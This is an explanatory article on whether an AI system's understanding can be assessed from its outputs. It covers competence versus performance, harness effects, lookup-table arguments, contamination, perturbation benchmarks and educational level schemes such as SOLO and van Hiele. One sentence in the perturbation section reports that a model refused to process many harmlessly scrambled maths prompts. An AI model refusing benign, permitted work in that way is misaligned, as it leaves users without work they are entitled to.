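# Whether an AI system's level of understanding can be assessed from its outputs

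## What it means to judge understanding from outputs

Assessing an AI system's understanding means estimating how well it grasps some subject, such as arithmetic, contract law or a patient's state of mind. Teachers make such estimates about pupils every day, mostly from what pupils write, say and do. Similarly, people who evaluate AI systems usually see only what the system produces, and from that they have to judge how it will cope with cases nobody has tried yet. They often discover their mistakes too late. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) points to errors in healthcare and legal work that came to light only after the systems were in use.

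The same paper contains a thought experiment about two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP stores a table of measured distances for one second, two seconds and so on. EQUATION computes d = 0.5 × g × t², where d is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity (about 9.8 metres per second squared), so for two seconds it returns 19.6 metres. On the same test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%. EQUATION scores lower because its formula ignores air resistance, which affected the objects measured for LOOK-UP's table.

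Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists who disagree about whether LOOK-UP or EQUATION understands falling better. Dr Benchmark picks LOOK-UP, arguing that doing well on the test is at least part of what understanding is. Dr Decode picks EQUATION because its formula captures how distance depends on time, and treats the test score as at best an indirect sign of understanding. The two scientists agree on every fact about both systems, so measuring the scores further will not settle the argument.

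People disagree about whether good outputs constitute understanding or are only evidence of it. Most people, for example, treat a high bar exam score as evidence that a law graduate understands the law, because people who score highly have usually also studied cases, followed arguments and learned to apply rules to new facts. That inference relies on a pattern seen in people, so if a machine can reach the same score in a different way, the score is weaker evidence and the evaluator needs another reason to trust it. But for someone who thinks the score constitutes legal understanding, it makes no difference who or what sat the exam.

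Dr Benchmark can come to prefer EQUATION without looking inside either system, by asking both for the distance after 2.5 seconds, a time missing from the table. EQUATION returns about 30.6 metres and LOOK-UP returns nothing. So preferring EQUATION does not by itself commit anyone to Dr Decode's position, since they may only think that the original test was poor.

### Performance and competence

An output here is anything a system produces that an evaluator can observe, such as an answer, an explanation, written reasoning, or an action like running a program. Performance is how well the system does on a given occasion under given conditions. Competence is the underlying capacity that performance fully or partly expresses. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew this distinction in 1965 for human speakers, so applying it to machines might bring in a human notion of knowledge. Millière and Rathkopf (2026),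 in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, avoid this by defining competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, and performance as how close its actual behaviour comes to that standard.

Performance does not always reflect competence. A student who doesn't know the subject may do well in an exam by copying from a neighbour, while one who knows it may panic and do badly.

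Both students have counterparts among machines. A model may have met the test questions and their answers in its training text, in which case a high score is little evidence of how it would handle new questions. The panicking student's less familiar counterpart is a model that fails because it cannot reply in the format the test demands, even though it assigns the right answer the highest probability. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), discusses such failures on false-belief tests, in which someone moves a boy's chocolate while he is out of the room and the test-taker has to say where he will look for it.

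A system can succeed at a task without the competence the task is meant to test, or fail despite having it. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, asks whether a machine's failure reflects a missing capacity or something more superficial. Researchers doubt a machine's successes much more readily than its failures, which Millière and Rathkopf regard as a bias.

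Much depends on what counts as "ideal conditions" in their definition. A quiet room is a fair allowance for the nervous student. An open textbook probably isn't if the exam is meant to test memory, but it may be if the exam is meant to test reasoning. Evaluators of AI systems constantly have to decide which allowances are fair in the same way.

### What an evaluator can observe

Most of the systems in dispute are built around a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training adjusts the function's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. To produce an answer, a program repeatedly runs the model, draws one token according to the probabilities and adds it to the text. Developers usually train the model further to follow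 instructions, and many recent models also write out long reasoning before they answer.

An evaluator can read the model's answers and explanations, often its written reasoning, and, if the system can act, a record of its actions. Sometimes the evaluator can also see the probabilities the model gives to different pieces of text, which may support a different conclusion from its answers. Hu and Frank (2024), whose experiment Millière and Rathkopf describe, tested in two ways whether language models track grammar. They asked models which of two sentences was better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and they compared the probability that each model gave to each sentence. The models often did better when judged by the probabilities. A model can be sensitive to grammar and still fail at the extra task of answering a question about it. The experiment used an earlier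 generation of models, but the difference between the two measurements does not depend on how strong the model is.

A program draws each token by chance, so one question can get different answers on different runs. Evaluators can set a parameter called the temperature to zero, which makes the program always take the most probable token, but even that does not guarantee identical answers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the company sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

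The texts differed because computers round off numbers as they add, so the order of the additions slightly affects the sum, and that order can change with the number of requests a server handles together. When the company rewrote the relevant routines to keep the order constant, all 1,000 texts were identical. The first difference was harmless, since both phrases are true of Feynman. But an evaluator who asks a question only once can't tell whether the system gets it right nearly always or about half the time.

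### Which system, and which subject

The question "Does it understand?" is too vague to answer, so Chen and colleagues recast it as "Does S understand T?", where S is a named system and T is a named target.

It is easy to overlook the question of what a system is supposed to understand. "Language" could mean the meanings of words, English syntax, or what a speaker is hinting at, and a system might do well on one of these and badly on another. Understanding a programming language may not even be the same sort of thing as understanding a person. The scope of the claim can also be unclear. If EQUATION predicts accurately for objects in a vacuum, its scores are compatible both with the claim that it understands falling objects in general and with the claim that it understands only medium-sized objects falling where there is no air.

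As for the system, Chen and colleagues distinguish four things that people might have in mind:

- a general type of system, such as language models as a class;
- one particular trained model;
- a trained model together with resources it can draw on while working, such as a web search or a person's step-by-step instructions;
- a whole made up of the model and those resources, where the understanding need not sit in any one part.

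The same puzzles arise about people. We can ask whether a graduate understands formal logic, whether the graduate understands it with pencil and paper, and whether the scientific community understands something that no single scientist does.

The gap between a model alone and a model with equipment is large for current AI systems. Van Duijn and colleagues use the term *harness* for the code around a model that builds its prompts, calls its tools, stores its notes and runs it again for another step. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports GPT-6 Astra's scores with two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. It scored 62.7% with a standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. With a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, it scored 99.9% at lower cost.

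The harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra still scored 96.7% in the second harness with its reasoning effort set to none. The article also corrects a widespread comparison, which had appeared in TNW's own coverage, between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, a smaller but still very large lead. OpenAI had already made a related complaint in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), reporting that retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its conversations had tripled Sol's scores.

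The scores of 62.7% and 99.9% describe two systems that share a model, so neither is the single true score, and a claim about what "Astra" understands should specify which system it means. Sometimes an outsider can't identify the system, because many products send each question to one of several models without showing which.

### Abilities, models, history and experience

After specifying the system and what it is supposed to understand, an evaluator still has to define "understand". On an ability-based account, understanding is the ability to do certain things, such as answer questions about new cases or say what would happen if things were different. Good outputs can then be instances of the understanding itself, though the evaluator still has to infer a more general ability from the few outputs observed.

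On a model-based account, understanding is something internal to a system, such as a representation of how the subject works. Outputs can then only be evidence of understanding, because very different internal processes can produce the same output, as Defays (2026) observes in *Forms of Understanding in Artificial Intelligence*.

Some philosophers would also require the model or ability to have developed through the right kind of contact with its subject. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient, Alex, over many conversations. It has never dealt with another patient, Alex B., but she is so similar that conversations with her would have left it in exactly the same state. Anyone inclined to think that the therapist understands Alex but not Alex B. is relying on its history. Outputs could not reveal this history, because the same internal state produces the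 same outputs. Inspecting the system's internals would not reveal it either, so one would need a record of how the system reached that state.

The other possible requirement is conscious experience. This requirement is most plausible for understanding between people, where grasping someone's grief may depend on knowing what grief feels like. Outputs are not enough to show conscious experience either, even when an evaluator asks the system directly. When Defays asked ChatGPT in February 2026, it replied, "No. I predict patterns based on training data." He gives the reply little weight because developers train such systems not to claim consciousness, and a system trained to claim it might say yes. Van Duijn and colleagues also consider a model's reports about its own inner life weak evidence. Evaluators who insist on either requirement need evidence beyond outputs.

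### Four views and the questions between them

Most of the argument about assessment is over abilities and internal models, and it has produced four views. The first is that well-chosen outputs are enough. LOOK-UP, for example, fooled its examiners only because they never asked about a time missing from its table. The second is that answers can be sorted into ordered levels, as in teaching, so that an evaluator can place a system at a stage. The third, which Dr Decode shares, is that an evaluator has to look inside the system. The fourth is that a single level should be replaced by a profile of separate ability estimates for different kinds of demand.

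Which view looks best depends largely on four questions about how AI systems behave. The first is whether they misunderstand in the ways people do. A short exam works on people because someone who answers certain questions correctly rarely has bizarre gaps elsewhere, but it would show much less about a system whose errors fall in other places. The second is whether levels of understanding keep their order in AI systems, or whether a system can pass a hard level and fail an easier one. If it can, assigning it to a level hides the failure. The third is whether a correct explanation shows understanding, since a system may have learned to produce the explanation separately from the ability to use it. The fourth is whether failure shows a lack of understanding, since a system might understand something and still fail, like a student who panics in an exam.

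## The view that well-chosen outputs are enough

People who hold this view think that an evaluator who chooses the questions well can learn everything there is to know about a system's understanding without looking inside it. They do not think that every good score shows understanding. The best-known version of the idea comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

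### Understanding as something one can do

Turing compared his test to an oral exam, which teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it like a parrot. In his example, an examiner questions a poet about a sonnet that opens "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the poet replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner tries "a winter's day", which does scan, and the poet answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. A memorised commentary on the poem would be little help, because the examiner makes up the questions by altering the line.

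Turing was writing about intelligence, but Chen and colleagues point out that his test becomes an ability-based account of understanding if we define understanding as passing it. They find another precedent in Ludwig Wittgenstein's view that a word's meaning is its use in the language. Later philosophers extended this view to understanding, holding that a person understands the word "bottle" if they can use it appropriately in different contexts, whatever is going on in their head.

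The philosopher James Woodward points to a more specific ability, answering questions of the form "What if things had been different?" A stone dropped on Earth falls 19.6 metres in two seconds. Someone who understands falling can work out that on the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, it would fall a little over 3 metres in that time, while someone who has only memorised the figure for Earth can't.

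Daniel Wilkenfeld's account of 2013 combines an ability with something internal. To understand a thing, he proposed, is to have a representation of it that you can modify in small ways to draw useful inferences about the thing or to do something with it. A cook who understands a cake recipe can picture it without the eggs and work out what to use instead. Which inferences count depends on the context, so one person may understand a car by a driver's standards and not by a mechanic's. Wilkenfeld does require a representation, which an evaluator can't see. But it amounts to understanding only if its owner can manipulate it, and that usually shows in what they say and do. (Researchers have since built a scale for the understanding of algorithms on his account.)

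We also judge other people's understanding by their outputs. Teachers decide whether a pupil understands fractions without looking inside the pupil's brain, and they wouldn't know what to look for there. Turing made a similar reply to critics who said that a machine could pass his test and still not think. By their standard, he said, nobody could know that anyone else thinks, and people politely assume that everyone does. Critics who demand more of machines need a reason for the difference. They can point out that people resemble each other in how they come to give good answers, and that a machine may not resemble them. That is a reason to ask a machine more questions, or different ones, but it isn't obviously a reason to stop relying on questions.

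### Block's table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass Turing's test without any intelligence. Suppose the test lasts an hour. Only a finite number of typed conversations fit into an hour, so programmers could in principle write out every one in which the machine's side is sensible. Whatever the judge types, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and sends its next line. No judge could detect this from the replies. Yet all the intelligence in the replies is the programmers', and the machine only matches strings of letters. A longer test would require more stored conversations, but the number is finite for a test of any fixed length.

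If understanding were simply the ability to converse well for an hour, Block's machine would understand everything it talked about. Hardly anyone accepts that.

Nobody could build the table. If the judge had only 1,000 sensible remarks to choose from at each turn, and the conversation lasted 20 turns, the table would need 1,000 to the power of 20 conversations, or 10^60. The Earth contains roughly 10^50 atoms. Block anticipated this objection and answered that his machine only has to be possible in principle, because he was attacking a definition. He seems right, because a definition of understanding that covers a machine full of canned replies is a bad definition even if nobody could build the machine.

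An evaluator, however, is assessing a real machine, so the size of the table matters. Addition is the clearest example. There are 9 × 10^19 numbers with 20 digits, which make about 8 × 10^39 ordered pairs. If a system had stored 10^15 of these sums, far more than any training text could contain, the chance that a randomly chosen pair would be among them would be about 1 in 8 × 10^24. A system that gets even a handful of randomly chosen sums right is therefore working them out somehow.

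The argument works only with numbers this large. In *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, Ananya describes an experiment in which Nouha Dziri and her colleagues trained GPT-3, an early language model, on multiplication. They calculated that training it on every product of two five-digit numbers would take about 8.1 billion examples and cost over $12 million. But a table of those products would take up only about 80 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. So correct five-digit products do not rule out a table the way correct 20-digit sums do.

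GPT-3 behaved much like an incomplete lookup table. Dziri's team trained it on most of the multiplication problems up to four digits by two, and it was nearly perfect on the problems it had seen but did poorly on the rest. Some of its final answers were right even though the intermediate steps were wrong. GPT-3 is long out of date, but the team's method of holding back some of the problems works on any system.

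### Which procedure, and how far it reaches

Ruling out a lookup table doesn't establish which procedure the system uses or how widely that procedure applies. Wittgenstein imagined a teacher telling a pupil to keep adding two. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1,000, then continues 1,004, 1,008, 1,012, convinced he is going on in the same way. Every answer up to 1,000 fits both the teacher's rule and the pupil's.

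An adding system could have a similar fault. Suppose it works column by column but loses any carry that has to pass through five columns in a row that each add up to nine. With random 20-digit numbers, this happens in only about one in 15,000 sums, so the system would complete a test of 300 random sums without a mistake about 98% of the time. But it would always fail to add one to a row of twenty nines. That sum is a good example of a well-chosen test, and anyone who knows how carrying works would probably try it early on.

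The 300 random sums are still worth something, and statistics can say how much. If a system's true error rate is p, the chance that it answers n independent random questions without an error is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, statisticians set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 correct answers out of 300, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 answers without an error. The faulty adder's error rate on random sums is under 0.01%, well below both bounds.

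The bound holds only for the kind of question the evaluator sampled. The faulty adder would fail when an accountant added a penny to £9,999.99, and such sums are more common in accounts than in random tests because prices contain many more nines than random numbers do. The questions must also be independent. Fifty versions of one question don't count as fifty questions, since a system that misreads one version will probably misread most of the others.

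### What makes an output strong evidence

A correct answer is strong evidence of understanding if a system that lacked understanding would be unlikely to give it. The question therefore has to be new to the system, which is hard to arrange. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of programming ability, consists of 500 real problems from open-source software. The system writes a fix for each problem, and automated tests check whether it works. But the problems and the programmers' own fixes are public, and AI developers gather training text from the public web. When OpenAI audited the benchmark in February 2026, it found that models had seen some of the problems in training.

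This kind of overlap, called contamination, undermines both arguments above. A list of 500 fixes is small enough to store, so the argument from the table's size fails. The 3/n bound doesn't apply because problems that a model saw in training are not a random sample of the problems it will meet later. But contamination doesn't show that a model would have failed on a fresh problem. Outsiders usually can't check for contamination, because only the release of the training data would settle the matter, as the researcher Erik Arakelyan told Ananya.

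A system may also get a new question right for the wrong reason. The Winograd Schema Challenge tests common sense by asking what a pronoun refers to. In one item, a tree has crashed through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. A reader knows that people repair roofs, but a language model may have learned only that "roof" and "repaired" often occur together. Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested this in 2021 by altering the sentences until they made no sense. The model RoBERTa still chose the expected answer at least 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

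Evaluators can guard against such shortcuts with a perturbation test, which changes a question in a way that shouldn't affect the answer, or should affect it in a known way, and checks the result. Arakelyan's team reworded sentences without changing their meaning and asked six models of the time whether one sentence still followed from another. On material outside the training data, the models reversed up to 58% of their earlier correct decisions.

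Other tests change a familiar rule. Almost every sum in a model's training text will have been in base ten, where 27 + 62 is 89. In base nine, which has no digit 9, the answer is 100. GPT-4 did better than chance on base-nine sums but much worse than on base-ten ones. People would also do worse in base nine, so the drop alone doesn't show that GPT-4 had no grasp of addition. The sums it got right are, if anything, more telling, because it could hardly have memorised them.

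Benchmarks of unfamiliar games such as ARC-AGI-3 go further still, because the system has to discover the rules before it can apply them.

### GSM-Symbolic and its successors

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Apple, is the best-known perturbation test of language models. The researchers took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school word problems, and turned each into a template with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 questions. In a further version, they added a remark that seemed relevant but wasn't. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

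These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Changing the numbers lowered the models' scores more than changing the names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating solution steps from their training text rather than reasoning logically.

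The middle column is weak evidence for that. A score of 88% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so luck could account for much of a six-point drop. The Apple researchers treated the original scores as exact when they tested for statistical significance. Statisticians objected, and the researchers now concede in an appendix that the drops are not significant under the critics' assumptions.

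Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the models again, using a method that allows for some templates being harder than others. Performance changed significantly for only 8 of them. The new questions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and allowing for this made the change insignificant for 4 of the 8. For two models, Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation for the change other than patterns learnt from training data.

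They did not re-examine the problems with irrelevant remarks, where the drops in accuracy were far too large to be chance. Even these errors are slightly defensible, since a pupil might also wonder why anyone would mention the small kiwis. But o1-preview, the strongest model in the study, made mistakes that are harder to defend. Given today's prices and told that prices were 10% lower last year, it took 10% off before working out what a customer should pay now.

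Later models mostly avoid this mistake. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) used the same 100 questions to test four models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025. Its accuracy measure gives more weight to the most heavily altered questions. On the unaltered questions, o4-mini scored 0.98 and Gemini 0.94. With irrelevant sentences added, they scored 0.97 and 0.95. Rewording the questions also made little difference to their scores.

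On problems at this level, a strong model's mistake may now be a sign that the question is faulty. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) translated the templates into other languages and looked for faulty ones by reviewing every template on which Claude Opus 4.8 gave a wrong answer. One such template asked how much more likely one die roll was than another, without specifying whether the answer should be a ratio or a difference in percentage points.

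The models differ more under harder perturbations. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) took problems from AIME, a demanding American school mathematics contest, scrambled the text in 13 ways, such as reversing the letters in each word, and told the models how to undo each change. On average, GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while two smaller models with public weights lost about half. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, but mainly because it refused to process many of the scrambled prompts, so its score is weak evidence about its mathematical ability.

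A scrambled problem also tests whether a model can unscramble text. Gemini solved 99% of the 2024 set when Golikov and colleagues wrote the problems along the rows of a grid, in alternating directions, but 65% when they wrote the same problems up and down the columns.

The results on spelling mistakes conflict. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that simulated typing errors lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.4's Thinking mode by about 15 percentage points on average, whereas misspellings hardly affected o4-mini in Golsefid's test. The errors themselves may partly explain the difference, because Golsefid discarded any misspelt question whose numbers or meaning had changed.

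Perturbations can do more damage in longer tasks. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) covers scientific work over many turns of conversation, with perturbations that include confusing correlation with causation and pressing an authority's opinion on the model. One of the perturbations lowered Claude Opus 5's scores on four measures by 6 to 43 points. A model that has little trouble with reworded school problems may therefore still be easy to mislead in a long task.

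The questions in all of these tests are meant to have a correct answer, but Golsefid also altered hers so that they no longer had one. The four models noticed when essential information was missing in 92 to 95% of cases. But o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the older GPT-4o-mini noticed an impossible premise only 7 or 8% of the time, and otherwise they generally did the arithmetic and returned a number. The weakest of the four, Microsoft's phi4-mini, noticed 47% of the time. Her prompt asked for a numerical answer, which may have encouraged the models to give one, although it didn't stop them from pointing out missing information. She also used a language model to grade these replies and did not check its grades against human ones.

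## The view that answers can be sorted into levels, as teachers do

Two pupils can each get six out of ten questions right, one by remembering six facts and the other by applying a principle, sometimes wrongly. Most teachers would say that the second pupil understands more. Educators have built levelled models to make such judgements systematic. These schemes sort understanding into ordered stages and assign a learner to one of them.

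Levels appeal to evaluators because a level is supposed to give more information than a score. If a pupil is at the third of five levels, a teacher expects them to manage work at the lower two and struggle with the fourth, without having to test all of it. That expectation needs evidence, and the best-known schemes differ even in what they grade.

### Bloom's taxonomy grades tasks

In 1956 the American psychologist Benjamin Bloom and a committee of college examiners published a classification of educational goals, partly so that universities could exchange exam questions. Lorin Anderson and David Krathwohl led a revision in 2001, which has six kinds of cognitive process. Here is a task of each kind about the seasons:

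- Remember: give the date of the shortest day.
- Understand: explain in your own words why the days get shorter in autumn.
- Apply: work out which months are coldest in Chile.
- Analyse: pick out the facts about the Earth's orbit that have a bearing on the seasons.
- Evaluate: judge a classmate's claim that winter comes when the Earth is farthest from the Sun.
- Create: design a demonstration of the seasons with a lamp and a globe.

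Anderson and Krathwohl crossed these processes with four kinds of knowledge (facts, concepts, procedures and knowledge of one's own thinking) to form a grid, and a task belongs in one of its cells. "Understand" is only the second of the six processes, and its meaning there is narrower than the everyday one. Someone who can demonstrate the seasons with a lamp surely understands them in the everyday sense.

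A teacher can classify a task before anyone has attempted it, so the taxonomy can't show how a particular learner did it. A pupil who has memorised the textbook's explanation of short days can do the "understand" task by remembering. The label is accurate only for pupils who haven't seen the answer before. Contamination causes the same problem for benchmarks.

### SOLO grades answers

John Biggs and Kevin Collis published the SOLO ("structure of the observed learning outcome") taxonomy in 1982. They had started from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget's stages of child development, but found that the same pupil might reason at one stage in mathematics and at another in geography, or do better one day than the next. So they classified answers instead of pupils, according to how many relevant points an answer contains and how it connects them.

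Suppose a teacher in Britain asks a class, "Why is it colder in winter?"

| SOLO level | Answer | Reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Prestructural | "Because it's winter and there's snow." | Repeats the question and names an effect of the cold instead of a cause |
| Unistructural | "The Sun is lower in the sky." | One relevant point |
| Multistructural | "The Sun is lower, the days are shorter and the sunlight is weaker." | Several relevant points, with nothing to connect them |
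| Relational | "The Earth is tilted, and in winter our half leans away from the Sun. So the Sun stays low, its light is spread over more ground, and it shines for fewer hours. The ground gets less heat." | The tilt explains the other points, and together they explain the cold |
| Extended abstract | "What matters is how much heat each bit of ground gets in a day. So Australia has summer during our winter, and a planet with no tilt and a round orbit would have no seasons." | Draws out a general principle and applies it to cases the teacher didn't ask about |

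The difference between the multistructural and relational answers matters most for judging understanding. A pupil can collect the three points in the multistructural answer from three sentences in a textbook without seeing that they have a common cause.

Wrong answers are hard to assign to a level. Many people would say that winter is cold because the Earth is farther from the Sun, although the Earth is closest to the Sun in early January. Like the unistructural answer in the table, this answer gives one cause, but the cause is false. A pupil could build a well-connected explanation on it, so a teacher who grades structure also has to check accuracy.

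An answer's grade also depends on how the teacher asks. An astronomer who is told to give one reason will give a unistructural answer. Biggs and Collis graded the answer and left the learner's underlying capacity open, but people who use their scale often draw conclusions about the learner. *ToST* (Ling and Yu, 2026), for instance, measures how well an AI tutor teaches by grading its students' reasoning on the SOLO scale before and after the lesson and treating the difference as the students' progress.

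### The van Hiele levels grade learners

Dina van Hiele-Geldof and her husband Pierre van Hiele taught mathematics in Dutch secondary schools. They found geometry hard to teach, as Pegg (1992) recounts, and wrote companion doctoral theses about it at the University of Utrecht, which they completed in 1957. Dina's thesis describes a teaching experiment, and Pierre's sets out levels of thinking. Fenigstein, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Inferring Teachers' Geometric Content Knowledge*, give an example of what a learner can do at each of the five levels:

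1. Visualisation: tell a rectangle from a trapezoid by its overall look.
2. Analysis: say that a square has four right angles and four equal sides.
3. Informal deduction: conclude that a rectangle is a kind of parallelogram because it has all the defining properties of one.
4. Deduction: prove that opposite angles of a parallelogram are equal.
5. Rigour: work out how geometry changes when one of its axioms changes.

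(Some writers number the levels from 0 to 4.)

Fenigstein and colleagues also show how one question can separate two neighbouring levels. When asked whether a shape with four equal sides must be a rhombus, one student answers, "No, maybe it is a square." Another says yes, because a square is a type of rhombus. Both know that a square has four equal sides, but the first treats squares and rhombuses as separate kinds of shape, which is typical of Level 2. The second sees that one kind includes the other, which is Level 3 reasoning.

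The van Hieles, unlike Bloom or Biggs and Collis, meant their levels to describe the learner. A Level 2 pupil lacks some facts that a Level 3 pupil has, but also attaches a different meaning to the word "square". When a teacher explains something in Level 3 terms, a Level 2 pupil may not understand it at all.

Reaching a new level depends more on teaching than on age. In a passage from their 1957 article, which Colignatus (2015) translates in *Pierre van Hiele, David Tall and Hans Freudenthal*, the van Hieles propose the same approach for fields of knowledge other than geometry. Few people have used the levels in those fields.

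### Knowing what to do and knowing why

The British mathematician and psychologist Richard Skemp drew a simpler distinction in 1976. Someone with instrumental understanding knows a rule and can use it. Someone with relational understanding knows both what to do and why. (Skemp's "relational" is not the SOLO level of the same name, though the ideas are related.)

One of his examples is about pupils who had learnt to find an area by multiplying length by breadth. Their teacher asked for the area of a field 20 centimetres by 15 yards, and they answered "300 square centimetres". When the teacher asked why it wasn't 300 square yards, they said that area is always in square centimetres. These pupils would have correctly answered every ordinary question about rectangles in the textbook.

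Skemp compared the two kinds of understanding to two ways of knowing a town. As long as no road is closed, a visitor who has memorised a few routes gets to the station as reliably as a resident with a mental map of the town. He admitted that teachers have reasons to teach rules alone, because pupils learn them faster and soon get a page of right answers.

Memorised rules are a problem for levelled models because they let a pupil answer a question above their level. Pierre van Hiele called this reduction of level. Joyce Lowry came across it in 1987 when she taught area and perimeter to nine-year-olds from two school years. Seven of the nine fourth-graders tried to apply a rule for area or perimeter from memory, and none of the nine third-graders did. But once Lowry began teaching, the two groups ended up about equal, so the rule had given the older ones little advantage. Standard test questions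 can have the same problem. Researchers often check for Level 2 by showing pupils a rhombus and asking them to list its properties. *Assessing the Developpement of Geometrical Thinking* objects that pupils at Level 2 should be using properties to work things out and looking for new ones, as well as recalling those they have learnt.

Susan Pirie and Thomas Kieren doubted that learners move steadily up through levels. In 1994 they drew understanding as eight nested circles, with what the learner already knows at the centre, then layers for making mental images and noticing properties, and formal and inventive work towards the outside. Learners move outwards, but when they get stuck they return to an inner layer, which Pirie and Kieren called folding back. For example, a pupil who adds fractions by rule may meet a problem the rule doesn't seem to fit and go back to cutting up paper circles.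 The pupil is now cutting the paper to find out why the rule works, so they haven't slipped back to an earlier stage. A teacher who saw only the paper cutting would place the pupil too low.

### How a test turns answers into a level

In the early 1980s Zalman Usiskin and his team at the University of Chicago wrote what became the standard test of van Hiele levels, with five multiple-choice questions for each of the five levels. They gave it to about 2,500 students in five American states at the beginning and end of a year-long geometry course, according to *Van Hiele Levels and Achievement in Secondary School Geometry*, a page about the study from the university's mathematics project, UCSMP.

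Turning 25 answers into one level takes two decisions. One is the mastery criterion, the share of items a learner must get right to be credited with a level. Usiskin considered three out of five and four out of five. Each question has five options, so a student who guesses has a 5.8% chance of getting at least three right and a 0.7% chance of getting at least four. Under the stricter criterion, fewer students pass by luck, but more students who know the material fail. A student who gets each question right 80% of the time will fail to meet the three-out-of-five criterion 5.8% of the time and the four-out-of-five criterion 26% of the time.

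The choice of criterion can change how many students are judged to have reached a level. *An investigation into the van Hiele levels of thinking*, a study of students in Newfoundland, reports that 47.1% of them were below the level needed to start deductive geometry under the three-out-of-five criterion, and 77.8% under the four-out-of-five criterion, based on the same answers.

The other decision is how to turn the levels a student has passed into a single level. Usiskin assigned a student to the highest level passed, if the student had also passed every level below it. He gave 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 points for passing Levels 1 to 5, so that every combination of levels has its own total. A student who passes Levels 1 and 2 gets 3 points and is at Level 2. A student who passes Levels 1, 2 and 4 gets 11 points and is not assigned a level.

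On the test at the start of the year, about 30% of students did not fit any level under the three-out-of-five criterion, and about 13% did not under the stricter one. Much of this was due to Level 5, where some questions were easier than questions meant for lower levels. Pierre van Hiele himself had stopped believing in Level 5 by 1980, and Usiskin concluded that it either didn't exist or couldn't be tested. With Level 5 left out, the shares fell to 15% and 8%.

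Some of these misfits must be due to chance. Under the three-out-of-five criterion, a student who is really at Level 1 and guesses at the other 20 questions has a 15% chance of failing Level 2 but passing at least one higher level by luck, and so fitting no level. Under the stricter criterion that hardly ever happens, but a student who has reached Level 3, and gets each question up to that level right 80% of the time, has only about a 40% chance of being placed there and nearly as high a chance of fitting no level. So a test with five questions per level would produce plenty of misfits even if every student had learnt geometry in the order the van Hieles described. The students who do fit are also only modest evidence for that order, partly because anyone who passes only Level 1 fits automatically.

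Usiskin also had a rule that assigned a level to most of the students who didn't fit one, for example by ignoring a single stray pass at a higher level. He didn't use it in his own analysis because it assumes the order he was trying to test.

The levels still had some practical use. Students who scored at a low level mostly failed at writing proofs, and those at a high level mostly succeeded. But an ordinary multiple-choice geometry test predicted success with proofs better than the van Hiele level did.

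### Cumulative order

Usiskin's rule relies on cumulative order, the assumption that whoever passes a level also passes every level below it. In the 1940s, the sociologist Louis Guttman worked out how to check such an assumption. If you ask people whether they are taller than 150 centimetres, 160, and so on up to 190, anyone who says yes to 180 must also say yes to the three lower heights. You can therefore tell from the number of yeses which questions a person said yes to. Questions with this property form a Guttman scale.

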